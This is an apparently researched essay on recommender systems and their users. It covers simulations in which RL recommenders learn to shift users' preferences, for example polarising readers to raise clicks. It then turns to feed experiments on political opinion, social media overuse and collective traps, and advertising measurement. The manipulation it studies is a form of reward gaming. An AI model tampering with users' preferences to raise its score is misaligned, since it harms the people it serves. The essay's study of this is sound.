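Changing its users can raise a system's score even if the system never plans ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become easier to predict. If each training step rewards only the current prediction, training normally can't steer the system towards the second, so Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to change users hidden. They showed that a different training method can reveal this incentive, even when the system is scored in the same way.

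The method they tested trains many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Between replacements, each learner has time to affect its own users, so one that happened to make them more predictable will score well and be copied.

They first tried this on a simple game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Learners rewarded only for the present round almost never cooperated, but large groups of them often did once the researchers added the copying step. Even without that step, one type of learner cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five, because its estimates counted points earned by the previous move as if the present move had earned them.

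Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Its readers grew more interested in whatever topic the site put at the top, and they visited less if the top story didn't interest them. With the copying step, predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had programmed those interests to change regardless, so the experiment shows only that the training method affected how much they changed. The audience also tended to shrink to a single type of reader. On a real platform, if moderate readers left, average figures could make it look as if moderates had become extremists.

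The researchers also tried moving learners between groups of users, so that none could benefit from the changes it had caused. This largely worked in the simple game but not on the news site.

Companies may do by hand what the copying step does automatically. Suppose a platform trains two versions of its software on single clicks, runs both for a month and keeps the one that people use more. The comparison could favour a version that changes people, even though neither was trained to affect anything beyond the next click. This is an inference from how such tests work, and it would apply even to a feed like X's, whose published formula scores posts only for the present visit.

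### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied software that does plan ahead. By their definition, a system exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that the same training wouldn't have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. The ten-step planner fits this definition, because it would show the user calm items if her chance of clicking on outrage stayed at 0.4 however much of it she saw.

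In one simulation, each session consisted of 30 political articles from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on each left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on each centrist or right-wing one. Every time she saw a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on later left-wing articles rose, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

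With a left-wing user, the software learned to start with left-wing and centrist articles, which helped it establish her politics. It then showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on, and spent the second half of the session on left-wing ones, which she now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly recommended centrist articles to the centrist user, on whom this tactic had no effect.

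Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that produced the polarising effect in their simulation, basing it loosely on a real experiment. In 2018 Christopher Bail and colleagues reported paying Twitter users to follow an account that reposted messages from their political opponents. Republicans became more conservative, but the change among Democrats was small enough to be due to chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so their simulation can't show whether a user has acquired a new taste, a new belief or just a habit of clicking.

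A much simpler program earned similar rewards. It picked articles at random for the first third of the session, then stuck to the source that had drawn the most clicks per article. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly led to tampering when a safer strategy would have earned about as much reward. But the result also suggests that a company could give up tampering without losing much engagement, at least if real users resemble the simulated ones.

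### Forecasting and penalising shifts

Before releasing a new recommender system, a platform could try to forecast how it would change people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to do this from ordinary records of what a feed offered people and what they chose.

Preferences don't appear in these records, so the method infers them. It assumes that people are more likely to choose items they value more. It then trains a neural network to estimate each person's next preferences from her history, and checks the estimates against what she chose next. To test a new recommender system, the researchers let it offer items to a simulated version of the person, have the network predict her choice, add that choice to her history and repeat. This forecasts how her preferences would develop under a feed she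 has never used.

The next step is to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues didn't try to define good changes. They listed some "safe shifts" that they considered fairly harmless, and treated large departures from them as a warning. One was no change at all. The other was the change that would occur if the feed picked items at random, which they used as a stand-in for having no recommender system. The distance from a safe shift is

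distance = Σ (value of chosen items by induced preferences − value of the same items by safe preferences)

If a feed has given someone a strong taste for outrage, the items she picks are worth a lot by her present preferences and little by her earlier ones, so the distance between the two sets of preferences is large. The penalised version of the system maximises the sum of the items' values under her present preferences, her original preferences and the preferences she would have had with a random feed.

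The researchers tested this on simulated users whose preferences drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Some preferences made users' choices less random, so a system could earn more by steering people towards them. The table shows the average value of the items users chose, judged in each of the three ways. (The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.)

| Recommender system | By present preferences | By original preferences | By random-feed preferences | Total |
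|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system pleased users most when judged by their current preferences, but its items had slightly negative value when judged by their original ones. The penalty largely corrected this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30 per cent, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The loss was only about 8 per cent compared with the unpenalised short-horizon system. The penalised systems' high totals are unsurprising because the researchers trained them to maximise the total.

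Those figures come from systems trained with direct access to the simulated users, which a company wouldn't have before release. When the researchers trained the long-horizon systems on the neural network's forecasts instead, the penalised system still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The network overestimated the unpenalised system's total at 7.17 but ranked the two correctly.

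Real people may change in ways that the network can't learn from their clicks, and the assumed link between preferences and choices may be wrong. The penalty would also apply to a feed that helped someone discover jazz, if neither her old preferences nor a random feed would have led her to it.

### Why short horizons don't prevent it

The short-horizon system in that simulation also moved users away from their original preferences, though less than the long-horizon one. The calm and outrage example shows how this can happen. If outrage items started at 0.55 instead of 0.4, a one-step system would show them from the first round simply because they got more clicks, and the user would still end up clicking on 90 per cent of them. This wouldn't count as user tampering, since the system would show the same items to someone who never changed, but the user would change just as much. Even if outrage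 items started at 0.4, showing two of them as an experiment would raise their click rate to 0.6, against 0.5 for calm items, and a one-step system would then show only outrage.

A system with a short horizon can also miss delayed harms. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust later recommendations less, and a one-step system ignores that loss of trust. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They conclude that no choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people. A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to raise engagement, but it also lets the system account for the users that some kinds eventually drive away.

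### Impulsive and reflective users

A feed can also waste people's time without changing them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. In their model, the company tries to make users better off but can observe only how long they stay.

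Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. On average, a visit works out as follows:

items seen = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value to the reflective self = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

The variable v is what an item is worth to the user's reflective self while she is still interested, and W is what she could gain by spending the time elsewhere. The probability q is the chance that she stays interested after each item, and p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to see another, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness. The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that she wants. The second covers the part after she has had enough, when each item gives her nothing and takes up time in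 which she could have gained W.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so she wants to see five items on average and gains 1 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Items seen | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A company that maximised the length of her visits would end up in the last row, where she sees twice as many items as she wants and gains nothing overall. If p rose any further, she would stop visiting, which may be why some heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. If the company instead made the items interesting for longer, raising q to 0.9 and leaving p at 0, she would again see ten items but would gain 10. The company couldn't tell these two cases apart from the length of her visit.

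Moreishness isn't always bad. If raising p from 0 to 0.5 also made each item better, so that v rose from 2 to 2.4, her gain would rise from 5 to 6. The model also assumes that she correctly foresees what a visit will be worth, so she never keeps visiting at an expected loss. Someone who underestimates the pull of the next video might keep visiting at a loss for years.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of a user's reflective self as her real preferences, and as fixed. This gives a clear answer about when engagement harms her, unless the feed changes what she would endorse on reflection.

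### Which version of the person counts

In 2024, Carroll and colleagues extended the decision process to let the user's way of judging outcomes change. In their example, a feed can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, Bob would never want to see conspiracy content, but afterwards he would always want it. No strategy is best by both his earlier and later standards. A system that maximises the sum of his judgements, each made by his standards at the time, will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead, because his later approval outweighs his initial objection.

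Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him, unless he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learned what he liked. In that case, the system would work to keep him one, even if he began to have doubts. This standard can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find problems with all of them.

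| Standard for judging what the system does | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Her preferences at the end | Excuses any influence she later approves of |
| Her preferences at the start | Can lock her into views she would have outgrown |
| The preferences she would have developed without the system | Rules out helping her do better than that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
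| Her preferences at each moment, with no influence on how they develop | Often leaves the system nothing useful to do |
| Her present preferences, for the next step only | Allows clickbait and may work less well |
| One set of preferences that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every set of preferences she might have, none of which may judge her worse off than without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |

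The 2022 penalty adds together the first, third and fourth of these standards. This is a compromise and doesn't solve the problem. Dixit and Norman had the same difficulty when they judged advertising by both old and new tastes. Mathematics can't settle the matter, because exactly the same numbers may describe someone learning to love conspiracy theories and someone learning to love exercise. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a definitive answer exists, but add that people often help friends whose goals are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

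### Evidence from real platforms

All these results come from theory or simulation, though publicity about them hasn't always made this clear. CITRIS, a research institute at the University of California, said the 2022 study had revealed that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", but every user in that study was simulated. Carroll and colleagues themselves wrote that no one had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice.

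Long-horizon training exists outside simulations. Besides YouTube's work, Facebook has experimented with reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. In 2023 Qingpeng Cai and colleagues described using it to bring users back to a very large short-video service. These systems have the kind of objective that could reward changing people, but this doesn't show that any of them learned to do so, or that changing people served that objective better than showing them what they already liked.

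That last possibility is the main objection to Russell's claim. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users but doubted that existing ones did. He or she argued that people are hard to change, so any gain from making them more predictable would be too small to detect amid random variation and the much larger gain from matching their present tastes. A commenter suggested more simply that the software shows extreme political posts because they get clicks, and that these posts may then make people more extreme. Random variation is less of an obstacle for a platform with hundreds of millions of users, which can detect very small effects. But the commenter's explanation fits the same observations as Russell's and doesn't require the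 system to optimise over a long period.

If Russell is right about the mechanism, shortening the system's planning horizon or penalising shifts in users' preferences should reduce the harm. If the simpler explanation is right, a shorter horizon would change little, and the platform would have to stop treating every click as a sign of value.

Recent experiments on real users answer parts of the question. The seven-week experiment on X found that its algorithmic feed moved some political opinions, but that doesn't show that training had favoured the feed because it moved them. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment on eight groups of about a million Netflix users each. For five weeks, each group saw more of one category, such as unscripted shows or films in a particular language, and less of the rest. This is a powerful way to measure how recommendations affect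 choices. To measure a preference shift, Netflix would also need to follow up by showing every group the same recommendations, as in the imagined oat-milk test, and to keep track of users who cancelled, in case the category had driven away people who disliked it.

Few outside researchers can run such a test. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists the usual obstacles to live experiments, including platforms' policies and short periods of observation, while simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold for real people. Simulated users run by language models have the same problem. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 of these users were recommended only action and horror films, and after about 20 pages they tended to rate those genres higher and others lower. The models may have been reproducing what people have written about the effects of repeated exposure.

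A platform could test Russell's mechanism directly by training two recommender systems on the same records, one rewarded only for immediate clicks and the other for clicks over the following months. It would then assign users to them at random. If both systems showed the same extreme posts, the simpler explanation would be enough. Russell's explanation would gain support if the second system kept showing posts that drew fewer clicks at first, and its users then changed in a way that produced enough extra clicks to make up the difference.

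But a system may also show someone an unpopular item to find out whether she likes it, which also reduces clicks now and brings more later. To distinguish this from changing users' tastes, the platform would have to look at users whose tastes it already knew well, because the system would have little left to learn about them.

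## What feed experiments show about opinions and about wanted use

Outsiders can't easily find out whether a feed's software has learned to change its users, but they can test the simpler claim that its ranking of posts affects people's political opinions. Several teams have run randomised tests of this since 2020, and their results seem at first to contradict one another.

### Switching the ranking off

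The first large test took place during the 2020 American election, when academics worked with Meta. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for about three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms than those who kept the ordinary ranked feed. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their political attitudes didn't detectably change. In companion experiments, hiding reshared posts or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

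This is good evidence that a few months without a ranked feed does little to the opinions of people who have used one for years, but weaker evidence about what the ranking had already done to them. A chronological feed also changes several things at once, and the effects of more untrustworthy posts and fewer insults might offset each other. The date may also matter. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in its ordinary feed. So the experiment compared the chronological feed with a stricter ranking than usual.

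### Switching the ranking on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran the seven-week experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could pay people to use a randomly assigned one. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 3,759 had previously used the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 1,206 had used the chronological one. About half of each group had to switch, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off separately.

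| Outcome | Change from switching the algorithm on | Change from switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
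| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

Chance would rarely produce differences as large as those in the middle column, but it could easily produce those in the last. When the researchers combined all the questions about policy and current events, they found that switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. That would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly moving, but the sample was too small to be sure.

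Neither switch detectably changed people's party loyalties or their affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party's supporters than towards the other party's. The feed seems to have influenced what people thought about Trump and Ukraine without making them dislike their opponents more.

Switching the algorithm off had no effect, and a small sample doesn't explain this. That comparison involved three times as many people, and its margin of error is narrow enough to rule out an equally large shift in the liberal direction.

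Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of what X's algorithm showed users, against 14.6 per cent of a chronological feed, and posts from news organisations made up 11.3 per cent against 26.7. The algorithm also introduced users to political activists they didn't follow, and people who switched it on began to follow more of the conservative ones. By the end, a chronological feed of the accounts they followed would have contained about 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

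Someone who later turns the algorithm off still follows those activists. This may also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on Facebook and Instagram. Their participants had used ranked feeds for years, so their chronological feeds may have consisted largely of accounts the ranking had led them to.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully test it, because nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again. On average, the people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, had more education and used X more for serious news than other users. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off. But people who choose to avoid a ranked feed may react to one differently for reasons that no survey recorded.

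### Changing what the ranking favours

Other researchers kept the ranked feed and changed which posts it favoured. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that rearranged X's "For You" feed before the user saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. For seven days in the summer of 2024, it moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added hostile posts to other people's.

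The 1,256 participants rated supporters of the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more gave ratings 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first effect could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 4 degrees. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were reading, but these effects were gone by the final survey. Showing people fewer or more hostile posts did not significantly affect how often they visited X or how many posts they liked and shared.

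Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison makes 2 degrees easier to picture, but it may overstate the effect's importance. They last measured the effect the day after the experiment, and it could have faded within a month, whereas the national trend has lasted for decades.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer and larger experiment. From September 2024 to February 2025 they altered what 9,386 people saw when they used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. They tried five rankings:

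- one that promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- one that did the same and also demoted insults and outrage
- one that replaced political posts with posts that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- one that replaced political posts with posts likely to interest both parties
- one that added news from reliable and politically varied sources

Together, these rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people rated their own party less warmly.

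An effect this small might be a fluke. The researchers measured ten main outcomes, so one could well have reached statistical significance by chance, and only 3,739 people answered the last survey. All five rankings appeared to reduce polarisation, but the researchers compared them all with the same control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would give. On the other hand, the researchers had announced in advance that they would pool the rankings, and the result is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found by a similar method.

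The new rankings cut time on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, but raised it on X by 19 seconds, so X's own ranking evidently didn't hold these users' attention as long as it could have. Although the new rankings made users less hostile, users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes.

### Why the results differ

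These experiments conflict less than they seem to. On Facebook, Instagram and X, taking a ranked feed away from people who had long used one had no detectable effect on their attitudes, but giving one to people without it did have an effect, at least on X. The two browser experiments also directly targeted hostile or constructive posts, while a chronological feed changes the number of such posts only incidentally. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives this last explanation.

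The platform matters as well. In 2023 X carried a lot of politics and its ranking favoured one side, so any influence would tend to shift the average opinion. A ranking that promoted both sides equally might push conservatives and liberals further apart without changing the average. The experiment on X is therefore good evidence about X in 2023, but only grounds for suspecting similar influence on TikTok or YouTube now.

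The best test of the explanation about followed accounts would start with people opening their first account. A platform could randomly give them a ranked or chronological feed for a year, then switch half of each group to the other feed and clear the list of followed accounts for some of those who switched. If opinions drifted back only among people whose lists it had cleared, Gauthier and colleagues would be right about why switching off the ranking has so little effect. If opinions didn't drift back even in that group, the ranking would have changed people's minds in a way that no longer depended on what they saw.

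Even that experiment would miss how the ranking influences what people write. To measure that, a platform would have to change the feed for whole communities whose members mostly follow one another, then compare them with other communities. Members of Stray's team are now building feeds for users of the social network Bluesky. These feeds would show whether such rankings work outside an experiment, but the people who choose them will probably already dislike hostile posts.

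### Whether people want the posts they see

A feed can leave someone's opinions unchanged and still give her something she doesn't want. She might be glad of each video she watches but regret watching for two hours. Or she might be content with the two hours but wish that neither she nor her friends had the app. Researchers need different evidence for each of these complaints.

The most direct way to find out whether people want to see a particular post is to ask them. Milli and colleagues did this with Twitter users, who valued the political posts chosen by Twitter's ranking less than those in a chronological feed. The researchers also used the answers to build a third feed from the ten posts each person most wanted to see more of, out of the roughly twenty that person had judged. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than Twitter's, but the improvement came almost entirely from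 removing posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

Defenders of revealed preference can reply that people give up nothing by answering a survey. They may say what they would like to be true of themselves, whereas Twitter's internal tests showed that users spent more time on the ranked feed. An unpleasant post can also be worth reading, for instance if it reports a scandal. These are fair points, but users who only wanted to look high-minded would probably have rejected the attacks on their opponents too. The result is just as much a problem for reformers who expect people's considered choices to produce a more civil feed. Breaking ties in favour of posts without hostility greatly reduced the attacks, but the researchers, not the users, chose that rule.

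The selection was also limited to twenty posts, half of which Twitter's ranking had chosen. Users might have picked polite posts from the other side if they had been able to choose from millions.

### Whether people want to spend so much time

Researchers can study time spent instead of posts by checking whether people limit their use when given the chance. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app on each participant's phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

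For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. People in the group cut their use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group. This suggests that part of their earlier use was habit, since using the apps less for a while made it easier to use them less later.

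The researchers also gave randomly chosen participants a tool for setting daily limits, which took effect the next day and blocked an app once its time ran out. Using it was optional, but 89 per cent did, and average app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which they would have had little reason to do if they could easily stop when they meant to.

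Allcott and colleagues then estimated how much people would use these apps if they had no trouble with self-control. The answer was 31 per cent less, or 48 minutes a day. This is much more than the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because it comes from an economic model that also includes the habit that overuse builds up. In simplified form:

total extra use = extra use from temptation / (1 − carry-over)

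Suppose temptation directly adds 30 minutes to a person's daily use, and each extra minute in one period leads to another 0.4 minutes in the next. Her total overuse will gradually rise to 50 minutes a day, or 30 / (1 − 0.4). *Digital Addiction* (2021) found that people pay little attention to how present use increases later use and are partly unaware of their self-control problems, so the limits they set for themselves would tend to be too loose.

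Individual results varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The participants were volunteers who had answered Facebook advertisements during the pandemic, before short videos took over many feeds. The researchers also guided them through setting their limits, and a tool hidden in a settings menu would do much less. The figures include time in web browsers, so some of the "social media" time was presumably ordinary reading and shopping.

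A defender of feeds could point out that about 42 per cent of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and could also ask why a limit that someone sets in the morning should count for more than her wish to keep watching in the evening. When she sets the limit, she may forget how tired she will be and how much she will enjoy watching.

The limits were more than stated wishes, because people actually set them and were willing to pay for them. They therefore reveal a preference too, and it conflicts with the one people reveal by scrolling. Allcott and colleagues trust the choice people make in advance, just as Kleinberg and colleagues trust the reflective self.

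Another part of the experiment may help decide between them. Some participants could override a limit at once, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and others couldn't override it at all. If people usually lose interest during a two-minute wait, they were probably acting on a passing impulse. If they usually wait and then carry on, it is harder to say that the morning's choice was what they really wanted.

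People can overuse apps and still be better off with them than without them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year. Estimates of the total value Americans get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

### The dispute over "addiction"

Economists use "addiction" to mean a combination of habit and poor self-control. Allcott and colleagues conclude that many people are addicted to social media in this sense. Psychiatrists use a stricter definition. The DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, classes gambling disorder as an addiction, in which people struggle to control their gambling and continue despite harm. The manual has no equivalent diagnosis for social media, and researchers still disagree about how to define one.

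Questionnaires can make addiction look very common. In the 2020 experiment, 84 per cent of people often or always showed at least one sign the researchers associated with moderate addiction, and 41 per cent showed at least one sign of more severe addiction. But the signs included checking the phone on waking, which over 70 per cent did and which can be harmless. Only 19 per cent thought their phone made their life worse. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood reported in 2025 that about 18 per cent of a sample of American Instagram users considered themselves at least somewhat addicted, but only about 2 per cent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. They argued that frequent use is usually habit, and that calling it addiction makes people feel less able to control it.

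Someone who wastes forty minutes a day on apps and wishes she didn't has a problem that economists can measure, but she may not have a disorder that a doctor would treat. The effects on well-being mostly fit this milder kind of problem. Paying people to use the apps less raised their overall well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better, and had no detectable effect on depression or anxiety. These results are averages, so the apps could still seriously harm a few people, and the experiment included no children.

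To show that a clinical disorder exists, researchers would need to follow heavy users for years. They would look for people who repeatedly failed to cut down and whose work, sleep or relationships suffered as a result. They would also check that depression or loneliness hadn't caused both problems. The jury that found Meta and Google liable in Los Angeles in March 2026 didn't have to decide whether such a disorder exists.

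### Whether people want the platform to exist

The median Facebook user's price of $31 a month was for leaving while their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, argue that this usual way of valuing a platform can make a harmful one look beneficial. Suppose a student thinks TikTok makes her life $10 a month worse than it would be if nobody had it. If she alone gave it up, she would miss the jokes and the invitations, and would be $60 a month worse off than in a world without it. She would therefore ask for the difference, $50 a month, to leave. An economist may then record TikTok as worth $50 a month to her, even though she would pay $10 a month for it to disappear.

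*Product market traps in social media* (2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. It used real payments to measure how much students wanted to be paid to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram accounts, first alone and then together with other students at their university. In an early version of the study (2023), the average TikTok user wanted $59 to deactivate alone for four weeks, but would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to do so. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. Both platforms made students better off by the usual measure, which is based on what people want to be paid to quit alone, but worse off once the harm of being left out is counted.

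This problem doesn't depend on weak self-control. A student who uses TikTok for exactly as long as she plans to can still be in the trap. The two problems can reinforce each other, because one person's overuse gives her friends another reason to stay.

Defenders of revealed preference can accept all of this and still say that each student is choosing sensibly, given what the others do. They can add that most popular products, including telephones and cars, put some pressure on people who don't have them. A student's answer also depends on how she imagines a campus without TikTok. If she pictured more parties but everyone moved to another app, she would have paid for nothing. Some students may also have been giving an opinion about what is good for other people. College students see one another every day, so they probably lose less when an app disappears than someone whose friends live abroad.

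People can sometimes escape such traps by agreeing to act together. Allcott and colleagues mention Wait Until 8th, an American campaign in which parents promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, at about age 14. Each pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same school year sign. More than 145,000 families have joined, which suggests that many parents felt pressure to buy phones they didn't want to buy.

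### Feeds that respond to feedback

If engagement is a poor guide to what people want, a platform could ask them and rank posts by their answers. Too few people answer surveys to rank a feed from their answers alone, so companies train software to predict how everyone else would answer. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes such a system for short videos on Facebook, which uses surveys in the feed about whether a video matches the viewer's interests. Meta reports that adding these predictions to the ranking increased engagement and satisfaction and brought more users back.

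That is encouraging, because it suggests that a company can sometimes listen to its users without losing money. But Meta has more reason to publicise a success than a failure. A survey about single videos also can't detect the complaint that Allcott and colleagues studied, since a person may truthfully say that every video suited her and still regret spending the evening watching them.

Asking for feedback over a longer period might reveal more. In 2023, WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* described a study by academics and Meta employees that would adjust volunteers' Facebook feeds in response to their feedback for several months. The article reported no results.

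Companies may overlook the benefits of better feeds because they usually test changes for only a week or two. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathers the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that early results usually point in the right direction. In 95 per cent of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of results would have led to the same decision as two months. But changes to content quality were an exception.

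| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook weakened its rules against clickbait and other poor content for a random group | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Viewing time down 0.5 per cent after three weeks | Viewing time above the comparison group after three months |

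In each of these cases, a company that judged by the early result would have kept the worse feed. The experts also thought such reversals are overrepresented in published research because they make better stories than tests with unsurprising results.

The table gives defenders some support, since people seem to return in the long run to services that treat them better. But the later results still measure only use, so they don't show whether the people who came back to YouTube were glad to be watching more of it or had just formed a stronger habit because the videos were better.

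Allcott and colleagues suggest a testable distinction between features that make people want to allow themselves more time on an app in future and features that make them want to restrict it. Both kinds increase use now. A platform could turn on autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, for a random half of its users for a month, then ask everyone to choose whether to have it the following month, with a small payment attached to the choice so that they took it seriously. If autoplay made people watch more and most of those who had tried it chose to keep it, it would be hard to call the extra viewing unwanted. If they watched more and then gave up money to be rid of it, the company could no longer claim that viewing time showed what they wanted. The experiment would also separate better content from greater moreishness, which looked identical in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

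To test for a collective trap, researchers would need whole groups to leave a platform together. They could ask students at several universities whether they wished TikTok didn't exist, then pay nearly everyone at a random half of those universities to give it up for a term. At the end, the students who had gone without it could vote in secret on whether they wanted it back.

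## How much advertising changes what people buy

It can take a study of millions of people to show that an advertisement has paid for itself, even when the seller has a record of every purchase, while a few thousand can be enough to show that a feed has shifted political opinions. The advertisement's effect is harder to detect because most people who see it buy nothing from the advertiser that month, a few spend hundreds of dollars, and the advertisement may change average spending by only a few cents.

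### Why a trial of two million people may not be enough

The economists Lewis and Rao examined this problem in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), published in final form as *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015). They used 25 randomised trials in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on online advertising. A typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. If the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit, it needs 28 cents of extra sales per person to break even, and 35 cents to earn a 25 per cent return. During the campaign, the average person spent $7 with the retailer, with a standard deviation of $75.

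The margin of error in such a trial is roughly

margin = 1.96 × standard deviation × √(2 / n)

where n is the number of people in each group. With a million people in each, it is 21 cents. A retailer that measured an effect of 35 cents would therefore know only that the true effect was probably between 14 and 56 cents. At the low end it has lost half its money, and at the high end it has doubled it. To know the return to within 10 percentage points either way, it would need about 55 million people in each group.

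Only three of the 25 trials were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50 per cent return from breaking even. The median retail trial would have had to be 61 times larger to distinguish a 10 per cent return from breaking even. Lewis and Rao think this lack of reliable feedback helps explain why similar big advertisers in the same industry spend very different amounts on advertising. They warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products.

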